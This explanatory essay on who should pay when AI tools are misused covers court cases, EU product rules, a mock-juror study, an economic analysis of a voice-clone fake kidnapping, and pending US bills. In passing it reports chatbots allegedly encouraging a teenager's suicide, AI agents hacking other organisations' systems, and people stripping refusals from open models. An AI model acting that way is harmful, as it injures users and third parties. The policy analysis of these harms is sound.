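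The Supreme Court has been reluctant to make a general service pay merely because it knew some customers were breaking the law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting it. The companies knew the group used their platforms, and their algorithms recommended its posts. The court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had no special connection to the attack.

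In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies won a $1 billion jury verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March 2026. It held that a provider is liable for customers' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. The provider must have either encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

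These decisions help AI companies against claims that they joined in the offender's wrong, which the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also make. They help less against negligence claims, which concern the company's own carelessness and don't require intent to assist a criminal. The facts also differ. Cox carried data without writing any of it, and Twitter's algorithms sorted posts the same way whatever they contained, but a chatbot that helps a user who has described a planned attack writes that help for her. A developer that only failed to close an account, and whose model never helped with the crime, looks much more like Twitter.

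### The user broke the terms of service

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discussed methods. OpenAI raised another defence in its November 2025 answer, attributing his death at least partly to his own misuse of the product. Its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also warned users in those terms not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

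Terms of use give a company grounds to close an account, and a user who lies to defeat a safeguard has made the harm harder to prevent. But the terms shouldn't be a complete defence. A company forbids a use because it expects somebody to attempt it, so the prohibition is also evidence that the misuse was foreseeable. In California, misuse defeats a product-liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and a company can reasonably foresee that a despairing teenager will ignore the terms.

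The defence is weaker still when a user harms somebody else. A contract can limit what the caller may claim from the voice service, but the father and the pupils at Tumbler Ridge never agreed to one. The company may be entitled to recover damages from an offender who broke his contract, but that is worth little if he is dead or nobody can find him.

### Europe's revised product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces its 1985 law on defective products, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the directive with the law in the United States, where no state has enacted strict liability for AI products.

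An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use. If the manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult.

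Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party, such as a hacker who exploits a security flaw, also contributed to the harm. Nor can a manufacturer exclude its liability by contract, so terms of service would not protect it. The victim still has to establish a defect. The directive's preamble counts misuse as foreseeable use only if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and gives the example of an inattentive machine operator. An extortionist is not much like an inattentive operator, so courts will have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to resist being used for extortion.

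The father could not recover the ransom under the directive in any case, because it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not a purely financial loss. He might have a claim if the call had caused him a diagnosed psychiatric illness, but only for the illness. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist who posts an altered model.

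In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The father might have used it, since national negligence rules can cover financial loss, but he would have struggled to get evidence from the voice service because it isn't high-risk. The proposal was not meant to cover harm that a person chose to cause after an AI system had only given information or advice, so it would have excluded most chatbot cases like Tumbler Ridge. A European victim who can't use the product rules must now rely on the negligence law of one of 27 countries.

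### How jurors divide the fault

Suppose the father's case did reach an American jury, which put 80% of the fault on the caller, 15% on the voice service and 5% on the father for not ringing his daughter. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the service would owe $1,500. Under joint and several liability, the father could collect $9,500 from the service, which would have to bear the caller's share if nobody found the caller. The American Law Institute favours joint and several liability when a defendant failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong. In the few states that still apply contributory negligence, the father would recover nothing because he was 5% at fault.

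Nguyen and colleagues tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

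About 36% of participants had given the AI system some of the fault in at least one story. In 71 of 97 such judgements (73%), they transferred at least some of that share to the victim or the user. One might have expected all of it to go to the deployer, much as an employer answers for an employee.

This figure may overstate the shift, because the victim's and user's shares also rise when someone scales up all the remaining shares in proportion after the AI system is removed. The victim or user gained more than this proportional increase in 26 of 95 judgements (27%). One participant had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. After the AI system was removed, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the deployer's fell to 30%. On a loss of $100,000, the victim's extra 15 points would cost her $15,000.

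The experiment is less informative about deliberate crime. The researchers designed all four stories as unintentional wrongs, and wrote the kidnapping story so that the deployer had not contributed to the harm. Only about 16% of judgements in that story assigned any fault to the AI system. Participants each read a paragraph and decided alone, whereas jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. Jurors might judge a company quite differently if it had the kidnap script on its servers.

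In a third stage, the researchers explained the rules on damages and showed participants how each percentage would change the payments. Participants rarely moved a party's share across a threshold that would transform the result, such as the one at which a victim recovers nothing. Those who did gave reasons unrelated to the money. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI jointly and severally liable, so that a victim can still collect in full when jurors shift blame from a company to a user who can't pay. This would not help when jurors shift blame onto the victim herself, because her share would still be deducted from the damages.

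## Which liability rule would divide the burden best?

Jurors dividing fault for a particular injury ask who behaved badly, while economists who study accident law ask which rule, announced in advance, would minimize the total cost to society of injuries and precautions. The answers can differ because the person most to blame may be someone no rule can influence.

### The cheapest way to avoid a loss

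The legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out the economic approach in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. He counted the harm accidents cause, what people spend to avoid them, the extra hardship when a loss falls on someone who can't absorb it, and the cost of running the courts. To keep the harm and the spending on avoidance low, he wanted the law to put a loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. That party will then take a precaution whenever it is cheaper than paying for the harm, and judges don't have to work out which precaution is right.

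Taken literally, this test picks the caller in the invented kidnapping, who could prevent the fraud at no cost by not making the call. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff reframed the test, asking which party is best placed to compare the cost of a harm with the cost of avoiding it and act on the result. The caller won't act on it, because he profits from the father's loss. So the least-cost avoider has to be one of the parties who would behave differently if they had to pay.

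Judge Learned Hand stated a formula for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A tug's crew mishandled mooring lines in New York harbour, and a barge drifted off and sank. The barge owner's attendant could have called for help if he had been aboard, but he had been away for 21 hours, so Hand made the owner bear part of the loss. Under his formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, *B* should be compared with the fall in *P* × *L*.

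Suppose a voice service makes a million clones a year, and offenders use 100 of them in fake kidnappings that cost $10,000 each. The chance that a given clone leads to a loss is 1 in 10,000, so *P* × *L* is $1 per clone. A consent check that costs 30 cents per clone and stops 60% of the frauds would prevent 60 cents of expected loss per clone, so a service that skips it is careless.

### A worked example

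Those invented frauds cost victims $1 million a year, and the check costs $300,000 a year. A bank could also delay payments to new payees, which would cost $200,000 and stop 40% of the frauds that get past the voice service. Or a government could advise the public, which would cost $25 million if ten million people each spent ten minutes on the advice and their time was worth $15 an hour. A generous assumption is that the advice would stop half the frauds.

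| Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses prevented | Net gain | Net gain if half the offenders whom the check stops switch to open-weight tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent check | $300,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Bank delay | $200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Check and delay | $500,000 | $760,000 | $260,000 | $80,000 |
| Advice to everyone | $25,000,000 | $500,000 | −$24,500,000 | −$24,500,000 |

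The check alone is the best choice if offenders don't switch. Adding the delay would cost $200,000 and prevent only another $160,000 of losses, because the check would already have stopped most of the frauds. But a court might hear a case against the bank alone. It would find that a $200,000 delay prevents $400,000 of losses, and would call the bank careless for not having one. If courts judge each company as though the other did nothing, both will take precautions, and the net gain will be $260,000 instead of $300,000. A court therefore has to know what precautions everyone else could take in order to apply Hand's formula properly.

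The check and the delay are equally good if one in six of the offenders whom the check blocks switches to an open-weight tool, because the check then stops 50% of frauds. If more switch, the delay alone is the best choice. If half switch, the check prevents only $300,000 of losses, which just covers its cost. Nobody has measured how many would switch, just as nobody knows how far Britain's refund rule pushed offenders towards foreign payments.

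Advice fails here for the reason Herley gives, since it costs $2.50 for each of ten million people. It would break even if a campaign could reach only 200,000 people and still stop half the frauds.

The table leaves out the victims' distress, which would favour more precautions. It also leaves out the harm precautions do to legitimate users, such as a woman who has lost her voice and can't record a consent statement, or a man whose honest payment arrives a day late. A court or legislature would also have to put a value on these harms, and would probably do it badly.

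### When the offender cannot pay

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed what he called the judgment-proof problem: someone who can't pay for all the harm he might do has too little reason to avoid it. A man with only $500 loses the same amount whether a court orders him to pay $10,000 or $10 million, and if nobody can find him he loses nothing. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, applies this to AI misuse. It argues that liability doesn't do enough to deter people who know they are breaking the law, and that victims go unpaid if they can sue only hostile actors with little money. It wants the law to hold responsible those best able to protect and compensate victims.

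Also in 1986, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman considered when it makes sense to hold "gatekeepers" liable for failing to stop another party's wrong. Gatekeepers can stop a wrong by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant does by refusing to certify false accounts. He thought this was sensible if ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoer and the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the wrong reliably, even if the wrongdoer objects or tries to go elsewhere, and the law must be able to get it to detect wrongs at a reasonable cost.

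The voice service meets most of these conditions. The police never identify the caller, so he has little fear of them. The service keeps his fee and loses nothing when he succeeds. An honest customer can record a consent statement in about a minute. Reliability is the weak point, because the caller can go to a laxer service or run an open-weight model at home.

The bank is harder to avoid because the money has to leave the father's account whichever tool cloned the voice, although the caller could demand cash or gift cards. But the bank has less information and will delay many honest payments for each fraud it stops. A company that runs a general chatbot has the most trouble meeting Kraakman's last condition, because it would have to infer people's purposes from private conversations, most of which have nothing to do with crime.

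### How the rules compare

Under negligence, a voice service that runs the check owes nothing for the $400,000 of fraud that still gets through, so the victims bear those losses. The court has to know what the check costs and how well it works, and the father has to show that the check would probably have stopped his caller.

That last requirement can produce odd results. If courts relied on averages, a check that stops 60% of frauds would more likely than not have stopped any given fraud, so every victim would win and a careless service would owe the full $1,000,000. If displacement reduced that figure to 30%, every victim would lose, even though the check would have saved three in ten of them. Judges usually want evidence about the individual caller, which is even harder to get when the caller has disappeared.

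Under strict liability, the service would pay $1,000,000 in damages without the check, or $400,000 in damages plus $300,000 for the check, so it would run the check without a court having to decide that it should. Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability also affects how much of an activity people carry on. The service would have to recover 70 cents per clone, compared with 30 cents under negligence, and customers who valued a clone at less than 70 cents would stop buying. That is a good result if the clones are a joke for a birthday party, but a bad one if they benefit strangers whom the service can't charge, which is why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for general models.

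Strict liability doesn't work if victims can't discover which service made the clone. If they can trace only one clone in four, the check reduces the damages the service expects to pay by $150,000, so the service won't spend $300,000 on it. Victims would have to trace at least half the clones for the check to be worth its cost. Record-keeping rules may therefore matter as much as the choice between negligence and strict liability.

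Displacement creates the opposite problem. When a blocked offender switches to an open-weight tool, the service no longer pays for the fraud, but the victim still loses the money. If half of the blocked offenders switched, the check would cut the service's liability by $600,000 but victims' losses by only $300,000, so the service would willingly pay $500,000 for a check worth much less to society.

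American courts may not have to face these problems soon. Ryan Calo, a law professor, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, without requiring victims to prove a defect. The bill would not make deployers or users liable, and it would not cover smaller harms such as a $10,000 theft.

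Making the service and the bank jointly and severally liable would be best for the father, but the effect on precautions depends on how the two companies then divide the losses. Suppose they divide them equally and neither has acted yet. The check would prevent $600,000 of losses but save the service only $300,000, which is what the check costs. The delay would prevent $400,000 and save the bank $200,000, which is also its cost, so neither company would gain by acting. Britain's equal split between sending and receiving firms has the same weakness in principle, although the firms with the worst records improved a great deal under it.

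Dividing liability by what each company could have prevented would restore the incentives, but a court would again need to know what each one could have done. The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes something similar in a second model bill, on product liability. Under the bill, developers, distributors and deployers could all be jointly and severally liable, with shares that reflect their actual contributions. The bill would also void contracts in which a frontier developer passes its liability on to smaller businesses.

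Conditional immunity protects a company from claims if it first takes certain steps. It is much like negligence, except that the legislature defines reasonable care in advance instead of leaving it to a jury. If immunity depended on a consent check, the voice service would install one at once, and a court would only have to confirm that it had. If the condition were publishing a safety policy, the service could qualify just by publishing one. In either case, victims of the remaining frauds would get nothing from the service, and a consent check requirement would go out of date once offenders learned to fake the consent statement.

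Compulsory insurance makes sure that somebody liable can pay, whichever rule decides who is liable. A voice service with only $200,000 in assets has no reason to spend $300,000 on a check, even under strict liability, because it can't lose more than it has. If it must insure, and the insurer understands the risk, its premium will be around $1,000,000 without the check and $400,000 with it, so the $300,000 check saves about $600,000. The company may still have to close if customers won't pay enough to cover its costs, and a high minimum level of insurance would keep out start-ups that would have been careful.

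Insurers would need to verify that the check was running, and would have little claims history for setting premiums. One new trick might also defeat many insured services in the same week, so the claims would arrive together. The American nuclear industry was similarly hard to insure because its potential losses were very large and rare. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage, and in return the law caps their total liability. Legislators could do the same for AI-enabled weapons. For voice fraud, where losses are small and frequent, ordinary insurance should be enough once insurers have a few years of claims data.

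| Rule for the voice service | What it gets the service to do | What a court must know | Who goes unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Run the check, if the service expects victims to trace it and win | The check's cost and effect, and whether it would have stopped this caller | Victims of frauds that a careful service would have missed |
| Strict liability | Run the check and raise prices to cover the remaining frauds | Which service made the clone | Victims who can't trace the clone, or who trace it to a bankrupt firm |
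| Joint liability with the bank | Depends on how the two split the bill | Whether each is liable, and its share | Hardly anyone, if one of them can pay |
| Conditional immunity | Whatever the condition requires | Whether the service met the condition | Every victim of a service that met it |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Run the check, if it lowers the premium | Which service made the clone | Victims of untraceable or uninsured tools |

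On these figures, strict liability with insurance is the best rule for a hosted voice service, provided victims can trace most clones and few offenders move to other tools. If victims can rarely trace clones, a regulator who can inspect the service will achieve more than any of these rules.

### The case against making toolmakers pay

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the least-cost-avoider test to reach a different conclusion. It objects to a US Senate bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act, that would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A stockbroking firm that uses a general model has a compliance department, which the developer lacks. Even an individual can usually buy legal advice about one planned transaction for less than it would cost a developer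 to guard against every possible violation.

Cato accepts that having a clearly identifiable defendant saves the legal system some administrative costs. But it thinks worse incentives would outweigh the saving, because lawyers would target the rich and famous AI company whenever they could, and the company would regularly pay for what somebody else did. Cato also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that holding AI providers fully liable for all the consequences of their output would probably bankrupt them.

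According to *The Fulcrum*, a federal AI policy framework includes the position that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits.

Cato's argument is convincing for people who want to obey the law. A stockbroker who might break a rule by accident will pay for advice to avoid doing so, so the user is often the least-cost avoider of user error. But the fake kidnapper means to break the law, and legal advice wouldn't change his mind. Once he is excluded from the comparison, the developer or deployer only has to be better at prevention than the father, the bank and the telephone company.

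Cato considers the user better placed than the developer because the user knows the specific transaction. This reasoning also counts against some toolmakers. In the kidnapping case, the voice service knew the specific job too, which favours liability for the service more than for the developer of the underlying model. A general chatbot is closer to Cato's example, because its developer often can't tell whether a request comes from a kidnapper or a playwright.

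The worry about rich defendants is partly about fairness, and it has some merit. A company that took every sensible precaution may feel wronged if it must still pay for a stranger's crime, as it would under strict liability but not under negligence. But somebody has to bear the father's $10,000 loss, and he took no part in the transaction between the service and the caller. Cowen's warning concerns liability for every kind of output, which is far broader than liability for the clones in the example, where the whole bill was 70 cents per clone.

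### Open-weight developers

An open-weight developer can't run the check, and it often charges nothing for a download, so it can't add 70 cents to the price. Under strict liability, its only effective precaution would be not to publish. That might be right for a model that could help build a biological weapon. For an ordinary voice model, it would also take the tool away from honest users, while copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

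Exempting open-weight developers also has a drawback. Hosted services would pay for checks and damages, while offenders would have a free alternative with neither. The example shows that a little switching is enough to undermine the check. Negligence is a middle course in which a court asks only what a careful developer would have done before release.

Axios raises a harder case, in which a business builds an agent on an open model, a cloud company hosts it, and the agent harms someone else. The business knows more about what the agent is for than the model's developer or the cloud company does, and can most easily switch it off. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy models should bear some too when their choices contribute to the harm.

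The law must also specify who is liable when someone alters a model. Under the Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill, a frontier developer remains responsible unless a third party changes the model substantially and unforeseeably. But anyone who publishes a model's weights can foresee that somebody will retrain it to stop refusing requests. Under that wording, the developer could remain liable even after other people removed the model's safeguards, which would be a strong reason not to publish the weights.

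### Five American bills

Legislators have proposed almost every combination of these rules. Two of the five bills below would shield developers, and the other three would make it easier to hold them liable.

| Proposal | Who would pay | On what condition | Would it help the father? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate) | Developers, and in some cases deployers | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect | Probably |
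| RISE Act (Senate) | Not the developer, which leaves the professional who used the product | The developer published its documentation and was not reckless | No |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Not the developer | The developer published its safety documents and was not reckless | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate) | Developers and operators of agents | An agent hacks something, and they were at fault | No |
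| CLAIM Act (House draft) | Developers | Their agents harm somebody | Perhaps, if cloning a voice counts |

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would help the father most. It would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, and breaking an express promise about its product. The developer would also be liable, even if it had taken all possible care, for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the father would avoid the rule that usually defeats negligence claims for purely financial losses.

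To prove careless design, he would have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. He could point to the recorded consent statement that Descript already used. The bill requires this proof for a negligence claim but doesn't make clear whether a strict-liability claim requires it too. If it does, the two claims will often lead to much the same result.

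The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal purposes, which would include the caller. A deployer who intentionally misuses a product is liable as if he were its developer. That adds little, because the caller was already liable and still can't be found. The voice service would probably count as a developer, because the bill defines that term to cover whoever produces or owns the product.

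Its most original provision deals with Shavell's problem. If the developer is insolvent or out of reach of the American courts, the claimant can hold the deployer liable for the developer's faults, and the deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer that did nothing wrong itself. This protects victims without compulsory insurance, but a hospital that runs an open-weight model from a bankrupt foreign start-up might have to answer for design choices it never made.

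The bill should also concern open-weight developers. It excuses a developer from strict liability for harm that comes solely from a "substantial modification", but a change that the developer authorised or could reasonably have anticipated doesn't qualify. Developers can easily anticipate that someone will remove a model's refusals, so they could still be strictly liable for the resulting harm.

The wording on joint fault is confused because it makes a developer and a deployer "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion of harm each caused. A victim might therefore recover less than the phrase suggests.

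Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, criticizes the bill's findings for treating chatbots' responsibility for deaths as established before any court had ruled on it. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. A Senate draft from March 2026, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, nevertheless contained very similar rules for developers and deployers, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

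The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would make a developer immune from liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used its product to serve a client and the product made an error. In return, the developer would have to publish a detailed description of the model and its main instructions, explain the product's known failures to professionals, and update all this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious fault. A developer that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct would lose the protection.

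This applies Cato's reasoning where it fits. A doctor wants to avoid mistakes, has the training to notice some of them, and usually carries insurance. Patients would still have somebody to sue, but a careful doctor might not be liable for an error nobody could have noticed, and the patient would then bear the loss. The bill would not apply to the kidnapping, because the caller has no licence or client. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still with the Senate Commerce Committee.

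The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, would give developers immunity for the most serious misuse. It covers "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by criminal conduct that a model carries out without meaningful human intervention. A developer would not be liable for these harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on the model. It could also qualify by accepting certain EU safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

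The victims of a careless developer would therefore get nothing from it. The threshold is also perverse, because the same carelessness could make a developer liable for ten deaths but not for a hundred. The developer must have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model, but people misuse a model after its release. A court could read this as protecting a developer that stopped monitoring on launch day.

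PPC Land reports that OpenAI supported SB 3444. The bill missed several committee deadlines and returned to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, which requires outside audits and incident reports from January 2027, though many of its provisions start only in 2028. Legal Examiner notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 315. The law gives victims no new claim, but they can still sue under existing law. SB 3444 would have prevented those suits in the largest cases.

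The AI Agent Accountability Act was a response to incidents in which AI companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had first planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. At the same hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers and warned that hacking laws can be hard to apply to agents because those laws often require proof of intent.

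*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy then introduced a bill with both criminal and civil liability. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, while developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

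The developer's part of that test is close to ordinary negligence, which is a low bar for a crime. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Executives whose companies can afford any fine would take that threat seriously. But it could also make companies withhold agents that find security flaws for honest customers, since any such agent can hack. The bill would apply both to runaway agents and to misuse, such as the extortion campaign against 17 organisations that Anthropic described in 2025. In misuse cases, the question would be whether the company's safeguards had been reasonable. The bill would not help the father, since his case did not involve hacking.

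Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is the least developed of the five. She published it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to the Targeted News Service. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* says it is meant to help people harmed by emerging AI systems claim damages. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. That addresses the father's position, since he had no contract with anyone who supplied the AI. But Trahan presented the draft as a response to harm caused by developers' agents, and a voice service that reads out a script at its customer's request is hardly an agent.

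None of the four federal proposals has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.
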